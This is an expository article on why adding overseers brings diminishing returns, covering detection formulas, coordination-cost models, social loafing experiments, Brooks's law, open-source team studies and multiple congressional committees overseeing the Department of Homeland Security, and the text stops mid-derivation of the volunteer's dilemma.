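# Diminishing returns to oversight with group size: how coordination costs limit the benefit of adding supervisors

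## What an extra overseer adds and what it costs

Diminishing returns to oversight means that each additional overseer of the same agent tends to help less than the one before. An overseer here is any person, body or program that checks another's work or conduct and can report or correct it, such as an auditor, a legislative committee, a second nurse checking a dose, or a program that reads another program's output. Past some number, an extra overseer may get in the way more than it helps. Economists, game theorists and engineers have each modelled this, but no model has become standard. In most of the models, the benefit rises and then flattens as the group grows, while the cost keeps rising.

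Diminishing returns can have four causes, only one of which is strictly a coordination cost, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them. Overseers catch faults that a colleague would have caught anyway (overlapping detection). They lose time, effort or accuracy because they have to communicate, agree and fit their work together (coordination cost). They put in less effort because someone else is also watching (free-riding). They also tend to miss the same faults (correlated errors).

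### One clerk, several supervisors

Suppose a clerk pays a company's bills, and one payment in each month's batch is wrong. A supervisor who checks the batch alone has a 50% chance of finding the error, so the detection probability, p, is 0.5. If catching the error saves the company 100, she saves it 50 a month on average, before subtracting her salary.

The company now adds a second supervisor, who is as good as the first and checks the same batch without talking to her. He also finds the error in half of all months, but in half of those she has already found it, so he adds 25. A third supervisor adds 12.5, a fourth 6.25, and a tenth about 0.1.

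The general formula comes from asking how a fault escapes. It escapes a group of n overseers only if every one of them misses it, and if they err independently the chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The group's chance of catching the fault is therefore

D(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and the n-th overseer raises that chance by

D(n) − D(n − 1) = p(1 − p)^(n − 1)

which is the chance that everybody before her missed the fault, multiplied by the chance that she finds it. Each newcomer adds 1 − p times what the last one added. Returns therefore fall fastest where the overseers are good. With p = 0.9, a second overseer adds 9 percentage points and a third adds 0.9. With p = 0.1 a second overseer also adds 9 points, but a third still adds 8.1.

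The overseers in this example spend no time coordinating, and none of them shirk. Returns still diminish because the number of faults is limited, so each extra overseer has fewer left to find. The returns never become negative, because D(n) keeps rising towards 1.

The curve fits real data well in at least one field, software usability testing. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) multiplied the same formula by the total number of flaws in an interface and fitted it to the number of flaws found in 11 studies. The participants were either evaluators, who judged a design against known principles, or test users, whom an experimenter watched. The average chance that one person would find a given flaw was 0.31.

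That average covers wide differences between evaluators. When three groups evaluated the same telephone banking system, the fitted chance was 0.21 for people with no special training, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for specialists who also knew that kind of interface. With these values, D(n) is 58% for one specialist who knew the kind of interface, 51% for three untrained evaluators and 61% for four. A better overseer can therefore be worth more than several extra ones.

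The formula holds only if the overseers are equally good, they make mistakes independently, and a single report is enough to stop the fault. The last condition fails when a group decides by vote, because two mistaken overseers can outvote the one who saw the fault.

### When to stop

If a catch is worth V and a group of n costs C(n) in total, the n-th overseer is worth adding as long as

V × p(1 − p)^(n − 1) > C(n) − C(n − 1).

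The left side is the value of the added detection, and the right side is the added cost. The optimal group size, n*, is the last n for which the inequality holds, at least in the ordinary case where the added cost does not shrink as the group grows. *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) gives the same rule for teams of workers. Output per member is a benefit B(n) minus a coordination cost C(n), and the best team size is where the two grow at the same rate. The benefit in that model comes from specialisation, with each member of a larger team doing a narrower set of tasks. The clerk's supervisors all do the same task, but the same rule determines when to stop adding them.

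Nielsen and Landauer applied the rule to the costs and savings of software projects. For a medium-large project, they assumed 41 flaws, a saving of $15,000 for each one found, a fixed cost of $4,000 and a further $600 for each evaluator. The best group size, n*, is then 16, because a seventeenth evaluator would save less than the $600 needed to add one. For a small project, with $1,000 saved per flaw, n* is 9. For a very large one, with $200,000 saved per flaw and all costs doubled, it is 21. Nielsen and Landauer offer these numbers as rough rules of thumb, but it follows from the formula that n* grows slowly, here little more than doubling while the saving per flaw grows two-hundredfold. In the clerk's case, if each supervisor costs a fixed amount, doubling the value of a catch justifies exactly one more supervisor.

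The best number of evaluators also depends on what the company is trying to maximise. For the medium-large project, the ratio of benefit to cost is highest at about four evaluators, but net benefit keeps rising up to the sixteenth because each added evaluator still brings in more than he costs.

A limit on the number of overseers in an organisation is not, by itself, evidence that they were getting in each other's way. The formula treats evaluators as working separately, and the $600 is the price of one more person's work, so neither includes coordination costs. Adding evaluators still stops being worthwhile at some point, because their findings overlap and each new evaluator finds fewer new problems for the same fee.

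### What shape the penalty takes

When overseers have to coordinate, a model needs a coordination penalty, a term that subtracts from the group's effectiveness or scales it down as the number of overseers, n, grows. Modellers have used several such terms, and the choice between them matters.

In the simplest case, coordination effort grows linearly with the number of supervisors. Suppose each supervisor after the first sends her findings to a coordinator, and every report takes the same effort to absorb. If each report takes 3 units of effort, a group of n supervisors requires 3(n − 1) units.

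The penalty is harsher if every supervisor must reconcile her findings with every other supervisor's. Each of n people has n − 1 colleagues, so counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or one pair for two people, three for three, ten for five and 45 for ten. *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations* (2019) takes a group's coordination cost as proportional to this number, as a first approximation. The n-th member adds n − 1 pairs, so each newcomer adds more coordination cost than the one before while contributing less.

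With a penalty of 3 for each pair of supervisors, the net value of the clerk's supervisors is 50, 72, 78.5, 75.75 and 66.9 for groups of one to five. The third supervisor adds 12.5 to detection and 6 to the penalty, while the fourth adds 6.25 to detection and 9 to the penalty, so the best group size, n*, is 3. If the penalty is instead 3 for each added supervisor, n* rises to 5, because the fifth supervisor still adds 3.125 to detection.

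Coordination can also take up working time, in which case each added supervisor leaves the others less time for checking. Suppose each supervisor loses a tenth of her time for every colleague she has to coordinate with. In a group of n where everyone coordinates with everyone else, she has a share 1 − 0.1(n − 1) of her time left for checking. If her chance of finding the error, p, shrinks in proportion, it falls from 0.5 when she works alone to 0.45 in a pair and 0.3 in a group of five. Five supervisors would then catch 83% of errors, compared with 97% if they spent no time coordinating.

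The time members lose to coordination depends heavily on who talks to whom. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) uses c for the share of a member's time that one communication link takes. If all n members talk to each other, each loses c(n − 1). If they report through a tree, the group has only n − 1 links. Each link takes time from the members at both ends, so the average member loses 2c(n − 1)/n, which stays below 2c however large the group becomes.

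The table gives the monthly value of the clerk's supervisors under each assumption, rounded to one decimal place, with salaries left out.

| Supervisors | No coordination cost | 3 per added supervisor | 3 per pair | A tenth of time per link, all talk to all | A tenth of time per link, reporting tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
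| 3 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 81.8 |
| 4 | 93.8 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 82.1 | 89.1 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 84.9 | 66.9 | 83.2 | 93.4 |
| 6 | 98.4 | 83.4 | 53.4 | 82.2 | 96.1 |

Depending on the arrangement, the best group has three members, five, or no size limit, but the row for two supervisors shows almost none of this difference. A company that has tried only one and two supervisors cannot tell the flat fee from the pairwise fee, because both cost 3. It also cannot tell the talkative group from the tree. The differences appear only in larger groups, where a wrong guess is expensive.

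At least with these numbers, a company unsure whether the penalty applies per added supervisor or per pair should lean towards the smaller group. If it stops at three supervisors and the true penalty is 3 per added supervisor, it forgoes 3.4 a month, but if it goes to five and the true penalty is 3 per pair, it forgoes 11.6. At seven supervisors, the pairwise penalty reduces the total to about 36, which is worse than having one supervisor.

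Better coordination can also remove the peak, even when the penalty keeps the same form. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms in which each worker's attention is split across m members, which multiplies output per worker by 1/(1 + m). The model also includes two opposing gains, one from dividing the work, which levels off, and one from building on colleagues' output, equal to (1 + m)^y, where y measures how well the members coordinate. The best size is 1.75/(1 − y) − 1, which gives six workers at y = 0.75 and between sixteen and seventeen at y = 0.9. At y = 1 or above, output per worker keeps rising with size, so there is no best size. Imas, Koh and Legg call this example a little ad hoc, and it concerns production, where members can divide the work, which supervisors checking the same batch do not. Still, it shows how sensitive an optimum can be to a quantity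 that hardly anyone measures.

### Less help, or actual harm

Adding an overseer brings diminishing returns when she helps less than the previous one did, and negative returns when she makes oversight worse overall. People often move from the first claim to the second, but the two claims need different evidence.

Computer engineers have a formula that separates the two cleanly. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, writes the capacity of n processors, relative to one, as

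n / (1 + σ(n − 1) + κn(n − 1)).

Here σ stands for time lost queueing for something shared, and κ for the time it takes to keep everybody's copy of the data consistent, pair by pair. With κ = 0 the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, an older result on parallel computing, in which capacity climbs towards a ceiling of 1/σ and never falls. With any positive κ, capacity peaks at n = √((1 − σ)/κ) and then declines, which Gunther calls retrograde. If σ = 0.05 and κ = 0, ten processors do the work of 6.9 and twenty do the work of 10.3. If κ is 0.01 instead, ten do the work of 4.3 and twenty do the work of only 3.5. Gunther likens the pairwise term to Brooks's law, the maxim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) likewise attributes diminishing returns to contention over shared resources and negative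 returns to the work of keeping everyone consistent. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) notes that the overhead of coordinating a larger system can exceed the work that the added units do.

In the clerk example, σ would correspond to supervisors waiting their turn with the only copy of the ledger, and κ to supervisors reconciling their notes. Waiting can make an extra supervisor useless, but she becomes harmful only when there is something like reconciling to do. The analogy is loose, because Gunther's formula describes how much work gets done and D(n) describes whether anyone notices a fault, but the distinction still holds.

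"The total" can mean either the share of errors caught or the net value of the group. With a penalty of 3 per pair, the fourth supervisor raises the share of errors caught from 87.5% to 93.75% but lowers the group's net value. In the group where everybody gives up a tenth of their time per colleague, the sixth supervisor lowers the share of errors caught from 83.2% to 82.2%. A company that counted only caught errors would notice the harm done by the sixth supervisor but would mistake the fourth for an improvement.

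### Measured shapes

Nothing in the theory settles which penalty applies, so somebody has to measure it. The measurements so far do not agree on one shape.

*What makes Individual I's a Collective We; Coordination mechanisms & costs* (2023) compares different kinds of coordination activity on Wikipedia with the number of people who have ever contributed. Two-way coordination, in which editors undo each other's changes and argue on talk pages, grows roughly as the number of contributors to the power 1.3. Doubling the contributors therefore multiplies it by about 2.5, whereas linear growth would double it and growth in proportion to the number of pairs of contributors would roughly quadruple it. One-way coordination, in which administrators supervise and automated programs enforce rules, grows more slowly than the number of contributors. These figures measure the volume of activity, not its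 effect on the encyclopedia's quality, but they suggest that counting pairs overestimates how fast even two-way coordination grows here.

Teams of AI agents are easier to instrument, because every message leaves a record. Zarov and colleagues trained a language model to run as an organisation with a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and logged how much of its working time went on coordination. The share rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. The reporting-tree formula fitted these figures well (R² = 0.88), while the formula in which everyone talks to everyone did worse than a flat line. I would not lean too hard on this

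 result, since the ranking of the two formulas depends on counting the team's use of a shared archive as coordination, and the tree formula overstates the burden on the smallest teams.

Other experiments with AI agents had different results. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the amount of text the agents processed grew with the square of their number, as a count of pairs would predict. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared set-ups of one to seven agents and found that cost grew roughly linearly. In both, performance peaked at an intermediate size or complexity. Overhead can also depend on how the team is structured, which a penalty based on n alone cannot capture. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found an overhead, relative to a single agent, of 58% when the agents worked in isolation, 285% when they worked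 under a central coordinator, and 515% when they had a coordinator and also talked among themselves.

### Slacking and shared blind spots

A peak in performance does not reveal its own cause, and two of the possible causes involve no coordination at all.

Free-riding means doing less oversight because others are expected to do it and everyone shares the benefit. Suppose that each of the clerk's two supervisors skims the batch because they know the other is also checking it, and that p drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Together they catch 51% of errors, barely more than one careful supervisor. If three supervisors skim even more, at p = 0.2 each, they catch 49%, which is less than one careful supervisor would catch alone. Returns are then negative even though no time is lost to meetings. The cause is each overseer's incentive to do less, which is a subject for game theory.

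Overseers' errors are correlated when they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose half of the clerk's errors are glaring, so that any supervisor has a 0.8 chance of spotting them, and half are subtle, with a chance of 0.2. One supervisor still catches 50% on average. Two catch 66% instead of 75%, and three catch 74% instead of 87.5%, because the errors one supervisor misses are mostly subtle ones that the next is also likely to miss. Nielsen and Landauer found weak evidence of this in their data. Single evaluators found 33% of flaws on average, slightly more than the 31% implied by the fitted curve, and a small positive correlation between different people's finds would explain the difference.

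The effect can be far larger. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven model families separately judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. On the main dataset, the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. The judges exchanged no messages and did not have to reach agreement, so none of that shortfall can be a coordination cost.

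Economists have often used "coordination" more broadly. Becker and Murphy include shirking, miscommunication and "hold-up" (members using their indispensability to extract a larger share) in the cost of coordinating specialists. The total is enough for their purpose, which is to explain why workers do not specialise without limit. Someone designing oversight needs to know the separate parts, because shorter meetings do nothing about supervisors who skim, and making each supervisor personally answerable does nothing about a blind spot they all share. A model that treats all three losses as coordination costs also predicts that a group whose members never communicate will suffer none of them, and Kohli's judges are a clear counterexample.

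An experimenter can separate the causes by removing them one at a time. If overseers work without any contact, there is no coordination cost, but free-riding can persist as long as each knows that others are checking the same work. If each believes she is the only overseer, free-riding should disappear too. Any remaining gap between the number of faults the group catches and the number D(n) predicts from the overseers' individual records is due to correlated errors.

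## Rope-pulling teams and late software projects

Psychologists began separating these causes in the 1970s with rope-pulling and shouting experiments. Modellers who need a coordination penalty often borrow it from that work, or from Brooks's law about late software projects. Both sources are about how much a group produces, such as how hard it pulls or how much code it writes, rather than how many faults it catches.

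### Ringelmann's rope

In the 1880s Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how well workers moved a load by different methods of pushing and pulling. For decades psychologists knew the work only from a short German summary published in 1927, and some thought he was a German psychologist. In *Ringelmann rediscovered*, Kravitz and Martin (1986) examined the original report and noted that comparing groups with individuals had been a secondary interest of his.

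*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) repeats the figures from the German summary. People pulling alone averaged 63 kg, while groups of three pulled 160 kg and groups of eight pulled 248 kg. The average pull per person was 93% of the solo figure in pairs, 85% in threes and 49% in eights. Psychologists call this decline the Ringelmann effect.

In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term process loss for the gap between a group's potential, which is what its members could produce if nothing went to waste, and what they do produce. When a team pulls a rope, some of this is coordination loss, because people pull at different moments or in different directions. The rest is motivation loss, because they pull less hard.

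Steiner attributed Ringelmann's results mainly to coordination, and the figures seemed consistent with this. Eight people pulling separately would total 504 kg, so the group of eight lost 256 kg, or about 9 kg for each of its 28 pairs. The group of three lost 29 kg over three pairs, and the group of two lost about 9 kg over one pair. A fixed loss per pair, like the one in the example of the clerk's supervisors, fits these figures closely. It also implies that the total pull peaks, because if each newcomer adds 63 kg but reduces the total by 9 kg for every colleague already on the rope, the eighth person adds nothing.

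### Pulling with people who only pretend

Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, first tried to reproduce the decline. They had 102 male students, in 17 groups of six, pull alone and in groups of every size up to six. Footrests kept the students from slipping, and a crank held the rope taut so that nobody spent effort lifting it. Output per person fell to 91% of the solo level in pairs and 82% in threes, but only to 78% in groups of six. The differences between groups of three and groups of six were not statistically significant.

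In the second study, 36 students each pulled a rope with up to five of the experimenters' assistants. The student stood at the front in a blindfold. The assistant behind him swayed the rope an inch or two and made sounds of exertion, but only the student pulled. Bad timing between teammates therefore could not reduce the measured force, yet the students pulled at only 90% of their solo strength when they believed they had one partner, 85% with two and 86% with five.

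Comparing the two studies gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss came from reduced effort. Real groups of six lost 22 percentage points and sham groups of six lost 14, so reduced effort would account for nearly two-thirds of the loss. In threes it would account for 15 of the 18 points lost, and in pairs for the whole loss. Ingham and colleagues caution that differences in procedure rule out a strict comparison. Latané and colleagues worried that students who pulled alone may have been showing off, since the students who were not pulling stood and watched, giving a lone puller the largest audience.

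This doesn't prove that Ringelmann's workers were slacking. If they eased off about as much as the students did, that would explain roughly 15 of the 51 percentage points they lost in groups of eight. Most of the rest could have come from slipping feet and badly timed pulls, which the later apparatus largely prevented. According to Kravitz and Martin, Ringelmann blamed coordination, though he knew that motivation might play a part. The replication does undermine the use of his figures as a general law, because with better equipment the loss per person levelled off after the third puller.

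Ingham and colleagues also repeat a mistaken estimate that, on Ringelmann's figures, a sixteenth puller would add nothing to a team of fifteen. The estimate uses average output per person where it should use the team's total. If output per person falls by 7 percentage points with each newcomer, it is close to zero by the fifteenth, and the whole team pulls less than one person alone. The total would peak at about half that team size.

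### Clapping and shouting

Latané and colleagues wanted a task that was easier to run than rope-pulling. In their first experiment, eight groups of six male students clapped or cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time, alone, in pairs, or in groups of four or six. Sound pressure per person was 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in groups of four and 40% in groups of six.

These losses provide almost no evidence about effort, because unsynchronised sounds partly cancel and the pressure from n equally loud people grows only with the square root of n. Even if everyone had shouted at full strength, the figures per person would have been about 71%, 50% and 41%.

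Latané and colleagues designed a second experiment to address cancellation as a rival explanation. Six new groups of six students wore blindfolds and headphones playing recorded shouting, so they could not see or hear one another. On some trials, the experimenters told one student that others would shout with him, but told the others that he would shout alone. He shouted at 82% of his solo level when he believed he had one companion and at 74% when he believed he had five. When groups really did shout together, output per person was 66% of the solo level in pairs and 36% in sixes.

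The table shows output per person as a percentage of the solo level.

| Group size, real or believed | Ringelmann's rope | Rope, real groups (1974) | Rope, sham groups (1974) | Shouting, real groups (1979) | Shouting, sham groups (1979) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 91 | 90 | 66 | 82 |
| 3 | 85 | 82 | 85 | – | – |
| 6 | – | 78 | 86 | 36 | 74 |
| 8 | 49 | – | – | – | – |

Latané and colleagues concluded that about half the loss in shouting came from faulty coordination and half from reduced effort, which they named social loafing. That describes the pairs well, since reduced effort accounts for 18 of the 34 percentage points they lost. In the groups of six it accounts for 26 of 64, or about two-fifths. The coordination loss comes largely from acoustics rather than time spent in meetings, so the even split is a poor guide to what a committee would lose.

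In all of these experiments, returns diminished as groups grew, but larger groups still produced more in total. Six real pullers pulled 4.7 times as hard as one, and six real shouters produced 2.2 times as much sound as one.

### When people stop loafing

Latané and colleagues offer an explanation of loafing based on incentives. If nobody can tell the members' contributions apart, and all n members share the credit equally, each gets back only 1/n of what her own effort earns, so her incentive to work should shrink in proportion to 1/n. Measured effort fell far more slowly, and most people in these experiments kept working fairly hard for a small share of the credit. The curve that Latané and colleagues fitted to the sham groups implies that doubling the believed size of the group cuts effort by about 9%, whereas the incentive should halve.

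*Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) pooled 78 studies and found that one of the strongest influences on how much people loafed was whether anyone could evaluate their individual contributions. People loafed more when they expected their co-workers to perform well and less when they worked with acquaintances. They did not loaf at all in groups they valued highly. Women and people from Eastern cultures loafed less. To explain these results, Karau and Williams propose that people work hard when they expect their own effort to lead to a result they care about.

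Making individual results public also helps when people are tired. In *Social loafing under fatigue*, 64 male students worked almost continuously for 20 hours without sleep. Performance deteriorated more among those working as a group than among those working individually. In a second experiment, everyone worked in groups, and performance deteriorated less when the experimenters announced each member's result than when they announced only the group's.

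### Why a late project gets later

Frederick Brooks published his law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) after managing the development of a large operating system at IBM.

Suppose five programmers have 12 units of work left. Each spends 5% of her time keeping each colleague informed, which leaves 80% for programming. Together they complete 4 units a month, so they will finish in three months. The manager thinks this is too late and adds two people. If the newcomers could start at once and needed no extra attention, seven people at 80% would finish in 2.1 months.

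But newcomers have to learn the project, and somebody who knows it has to teach them. If teaching occupies one of the original five for a month, and the newcomers produce nothing in that time, the project finishes in 2.6 months instead.

Software tasks are also hard to divide. Nobody can test a program before someone has written it, however many testers are available. The manager has to redistribute work that five people have already begun, and if that adds 2 units of work, the finish moves to 2.9 months.

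The larger team also has 21 pairs of people, up from 10. Each member now loses 30% of her time to communication, and the finish moves to 3.2 months, later than if the manager had done nothing.

The outcome depends heavily on timing. With 24 units left, the same two newcomers would cut the remaining time from 6 months to about 5.7, because the team would have longer to make up the time lost to training and redistributing work. The extra communication is permanent, but at this size it doesn't cancel the added labour, since seven people at 70% still do more in a month than five at 80%. Brooks's law can therefore hold for a late project even if the larger team would be more productive once it had settled in.

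### Tests on open-source projects

Most later tests compare output per member in teams of different sizes. They do not measure lateness, so they provide evidence about the lasting drawbacks of larger teams but very little about the effects of training new members or redistributing work.

The most careful study is *Big Data = Big Insights?* by Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022). They studied 201 open-source projects on GitHub, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Most projects there are tiny, so they sampled evenly across ten ranges of team size, up to 1,711 members. They counted everyone who contributed code within a 42-week window as a member, and measured the volume of code changes in several ways. For a given pattern of collaboration, doubling the team was associated with a drop of between 22% and 30% in output per member.

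Doubling a team's size would still raise its total output by 40% to 56%, so the result supports diminishing returns but not negative ones. Some of the drop in output per member may have little to do with coordination. Someone who contributes one small fix counts as a full member, and large projects may attract more such people.

Data on who edits whose code provide better evidence of a coordination cost. Gote and colleagues found that members produced less when a larger share of their edits were to code that other people had written. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per member. Adding that share and the number of colleagues whose code each member edited to the model raised this to nearly half.

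Other researchers have found the opposite. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues for superlinear production, in which output grows faster than the number of contributors. Much of the dispute is over which projects to study. One side used 58 popular projects with more than 50 active developers each, and the other used 164 projects chosen at random, most of them probably small. According to *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024), Murić and colleagues also found superlinear growth in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, but it weakened in teams of more than ten.

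Small teams might gain from growing while large ones lose. Gote and colleagues found weak evidence of this on two of their eight measures, where output per member peaked at 7 or 19 people, but the peak disappeared once they accounted for the pattern of collaboration. They warn against reading either number as an optimal team size. Productivity could also affect team size, since a project that is going well attracts contributors.

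The choice of data-extraction tool can affect results too. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, used four independent tools to repeat three studies of software projects, one of them on collaboration and coordination. In several cases the measurements differed substantially between tools. Two studies' conclusions held with all four tools, but the differences changed the conclusion of the third.

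### Fitting the universal scalability law

Gunther's formula is usually called the universal scalability law. In it, σ represents queueing and κ represents keeping every pair of members consistent. Adding another member stops helping once κn² reaches 1 − σ, so the peak is at n = √((1 − σ)/κ). With σ = 0.05 and κ = 0.01, the peak is just under ten members.

Fitting the formula to Ringelmann's data gives values close to those illustrative ones. Dividing the formula by n gives output per person, and matching his figures for pairs and threes requires σ = 0.049 and κ = 0.013. With these values, the formula predicts that each person in a group of eight produces 48% of what they would alone, close to the 49% he measured, and that total output peaks at eight or nine people.

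The law fits the later experiments much less well. The same calculation, using Ingham and colleagues' results for pairs and threes, predicts 58% for groups of six, but they measured 78%. For the first clapping and shouting experiment, κ comes out negative, which makes no sense as a cost. In both cases the losses levelled off as the group grew, whereas a pairwise cost should have made them accelerate.

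Even a good fit would not identify the cause. Fitting the formula to the sham rope-pulling pairs would give a positive σ or κ because lost effort would appear in the model as delay, although nobody in that experiment was waiting for or reconciling anything.

### Which losses carry over to checking

Steiner called rope-pulling an additive task, because the group's result is the sum of its members' efforts. Catching a fault is closer to a disjunctive task, in which the group succeeds if any one member does. When two overseers catch the same fault, the second detection adds nothing, a loss that doesn't occur in rope-pulling. Any loafing among overseers would add to that loss.

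Loafing as mild as the students' would remove only part of the second supervisor's benefit. If the clerk's two supervisors each dropped to 90% of their solo effort, as the sham rope-pulling pairs did, and their chance of finding an error fell in proportion, from 0.5 to 0.45, together they would catch 70% of errors instead of 75%. If their effort dropped as much as that of the sham shouting pairs, they would catch 65%. The second supervisor would add nothing only if both dropped to about 59% of their solo effort.

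Some people who check do seem to slacken that much. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants watched an automated system for failures, and teams together performed no better than one person working alone. When participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and teams then did better than individuals. Latané and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people evaluating poems and editorials reported putting in less mental effort when they were among other unidentifiable evaluators.

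Checkers may loaf more than rope-pullers because their loafing is harder to detect. A lazy puller immediately lowers the reading on the gauge. But most of the payments in the clerk's batch are correct, so a supervisor who skims them will usually approve the same ones as a supervisor who reads them. Recording who approved each payment identifies a supervisor who skimmed only if somebody later finds out which payments were wrong. A colleague's reputation for thoroughness could also increase loafing, if supervisors resemble the people in Karau and Williams's studies who loafed when they expected their co-workers to do well.

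The coordination losses in these experiments are much less likely to carry over to supervision. Supervisors who check separately do not need to act at the same moment, as rope-pullers do, and their reports do not cancel one another as sound waves can.

Brooks's training burden applies to a new overseer, who has to learn the business from colleagues or from the people she is checking, but it is temporary. The difficulty of dividing work matters less, since several supervisors can read the same batch. Pairwise communication keeps taking up time only if supervisors have to reconcile their findings before anyone acts. If any one supervisor can stop a payment, most of that communication is unnecessary, though the company may have to deal with more false alarms.

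## Congressional committees overseeing one agency

In the US Congress, several committees can investigate the same agency without each other's permission. The best-known case is the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which the government formed in 2003 from 22 agencies and programs. Most of the committees that had overseen those agencies continued to oversee them. For instance, the Coast Guard moved to DHS from the Department of Transportation, but the House transportation committee kept the main responsibility for overseeing it.

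The 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees overseeing the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in 2004 and advised Congress to choose one main committee in each chamber. *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (Clinton, Lewis and Selin, 2014) uses a count of 108 that National Public Radio reported in 2010. The Atlantic Council's *Future of DHS Project* gives a count of "ninety-plus" from December 2020.

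Both chambers now have a main committee for homeland security, but other committees still claim some jurisdiction over it. The House rules for 2023 and 2024, reproduced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Report 118-967*, make that committee responsible for overall homeland security policy and the department's general management. Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026) describes Democrats' plans to investigate subjects from the rapid growth of immigration enforcement to staffing cuts at the department's cybersecurity agency.

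Most of these committees deal with only part of the department, so fewer of them watch any one program. When Clinton and colleagues surveyed federal executives, those in DHS reported that seven or eight committees, on average, actively oversaw their agency. Every agency has at least four, because each chamber has one committee that writes the laws governing the agency's programs and another that sets its budget.

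In 2020, six former secretaries and acting secretaries of the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to reduce the number of committees overseeing the department, as did the chair and two former chairs of the House Committee on Homeland Security. None of them was neutral, since the secretaries had spent years answering to these committees and the chairs' committee would have gained power. The Atlantic Council points out that Congress had not passed a comprehensive law authorising the department's work since 2002, and attributes this partly to overlapping committees.

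### Two committees and one audit

Committees can do too little oversight even when they agree about everything. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) shows why, using a game between two committees and an agency.

The agency will carry out a project that both committees want, and only the agency knows how expensive the project has to be. Each committee can pay C for an audit, which reveals this information with probability π and otherwise reveals nothing. The committees decide at the same time whether to audit, and each learns whatever the other discovers. Each then offers the agency its own rewards and penalties, such as favours or a public scolding, depending on the project's final cost. Finally, the agency decides how hard to work to keep the cost down.

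Unless an audit succeeds, an agency with an easy job can pretend that it is hard and collect a reward for little effort. The committees can discourage this by demanding less from agencies that report a hard job, but agencies whose job is hard then do less than they should. Having two committees makes this worse, because each weakens the agency's incentives without counting the other committee's loss. In the equation for the agency's effort, the term for this loss is twice as large as with a single overseer. After a successful audit, the loss disappears and two committees do as well as one.

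Let G be the value to each committee of knowing the answer. The first audit is then worth πG to each committee. The second adds only π(1 − π)G because it overlaps with the first, just as the clerk's second supervisor overlapped with the first.

The committees can audit too little because the one that audits pays the whole cost but receives only half of the joint benefit. Overlap alone would not cause this. Suppose G is 100 and π is 0.8. The first audit is worth 80 to each committee and 160 to both together, while the second is worth 16 to each and 32 together. The table shows what the committees do at different costs and what would be best for them jointly.

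| Cost of an audit | Audits the committees carry out | Audits that would be best for them jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 to 32 | 1 | 2 |
| 32 to 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 to 160 | 0 | 1 |
| Over 160 | 0 | 0 |

If an audit costs 100 and is worth 80 to each committee, neither will pay for it, although it is worth 160 to the two together. When audits are less reliable, the committees can skip two worthwhile audits. At π = 0.4, the first audit is worth 40 to each committee and the second is worth 24. If each audit costs 45, neither committee audits, although the first audit would be worth 80 to the two together and the second 48.

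A committee may also gain a private benefit from an audit, such as publicity for exposing waste. This benefit raises what the committee is willing to pay for the audit and the audit's joint value by the same amount. The cost ranges in which the committees audit too little therefore shift upward but do not narrow.

### How better audits can backfire

In Gailmard's model, the range of costs at which committees audit too little widens if Congress makes audits more reliable or gives the work to committees that care more about oversight. With G at 100, that range covers 75 units of cost when π is 0.5 and 96 units when π is 0.8. A more reliable audit does more for the committee that didn't conduct it, and the committee deciding whether to audit ignores that benefit.

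Better audits can even reduce the committees' total gain. Suppose an audit costs 20. At π = 0.72, a second audit is worth 20.16 to the committee that pays for it, so both committees audit. They learn the answer 92% of the time, and each gains about 72 after paying for its audit.

At π = 0.73, the second audit is worth only 19.71, so one committee stops auditing and the chance of learning the answer falls to 73%. The committee that still audits gains 53, and the other gains 73. If chance decides which committee audits, each can expect to gain 63, which is less than with the less reliable audit.

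Better audits backfire here only if the committees settle into fixed roles, so that one can count on the other to audit. They might instead each decide at random whether to audit. Gailmard writes that this would leave them worse off than having one fixed auditor, but with these numbers it leaves them better off. Each would audit more than 99% of the time and gain about 72.6, slightly more than before audits improved.

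### Waiting for somebody else

Each overseer is more tempted to wait for another to act as the number of overseers grows. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called the simplest version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does a job, but whoever does it bears the burden alone.

Suppose that an audit always succeeds, that its result is worth b to every overseer, and that it costs a quarter of b. In the symmetric equilibrium, all n overseers wait with the same probability, q, and none of them can gain by changing her behaviour. Auditing must then be exactly as attractive as waiting. An overseer who audits gains three-quarters of b for certain. One who waits gains b unless all n − 1 of the others wait too, so her expected gain is b(1 − q^(n − 1)). The two are equal when

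q^(n − 1) = 1/4.

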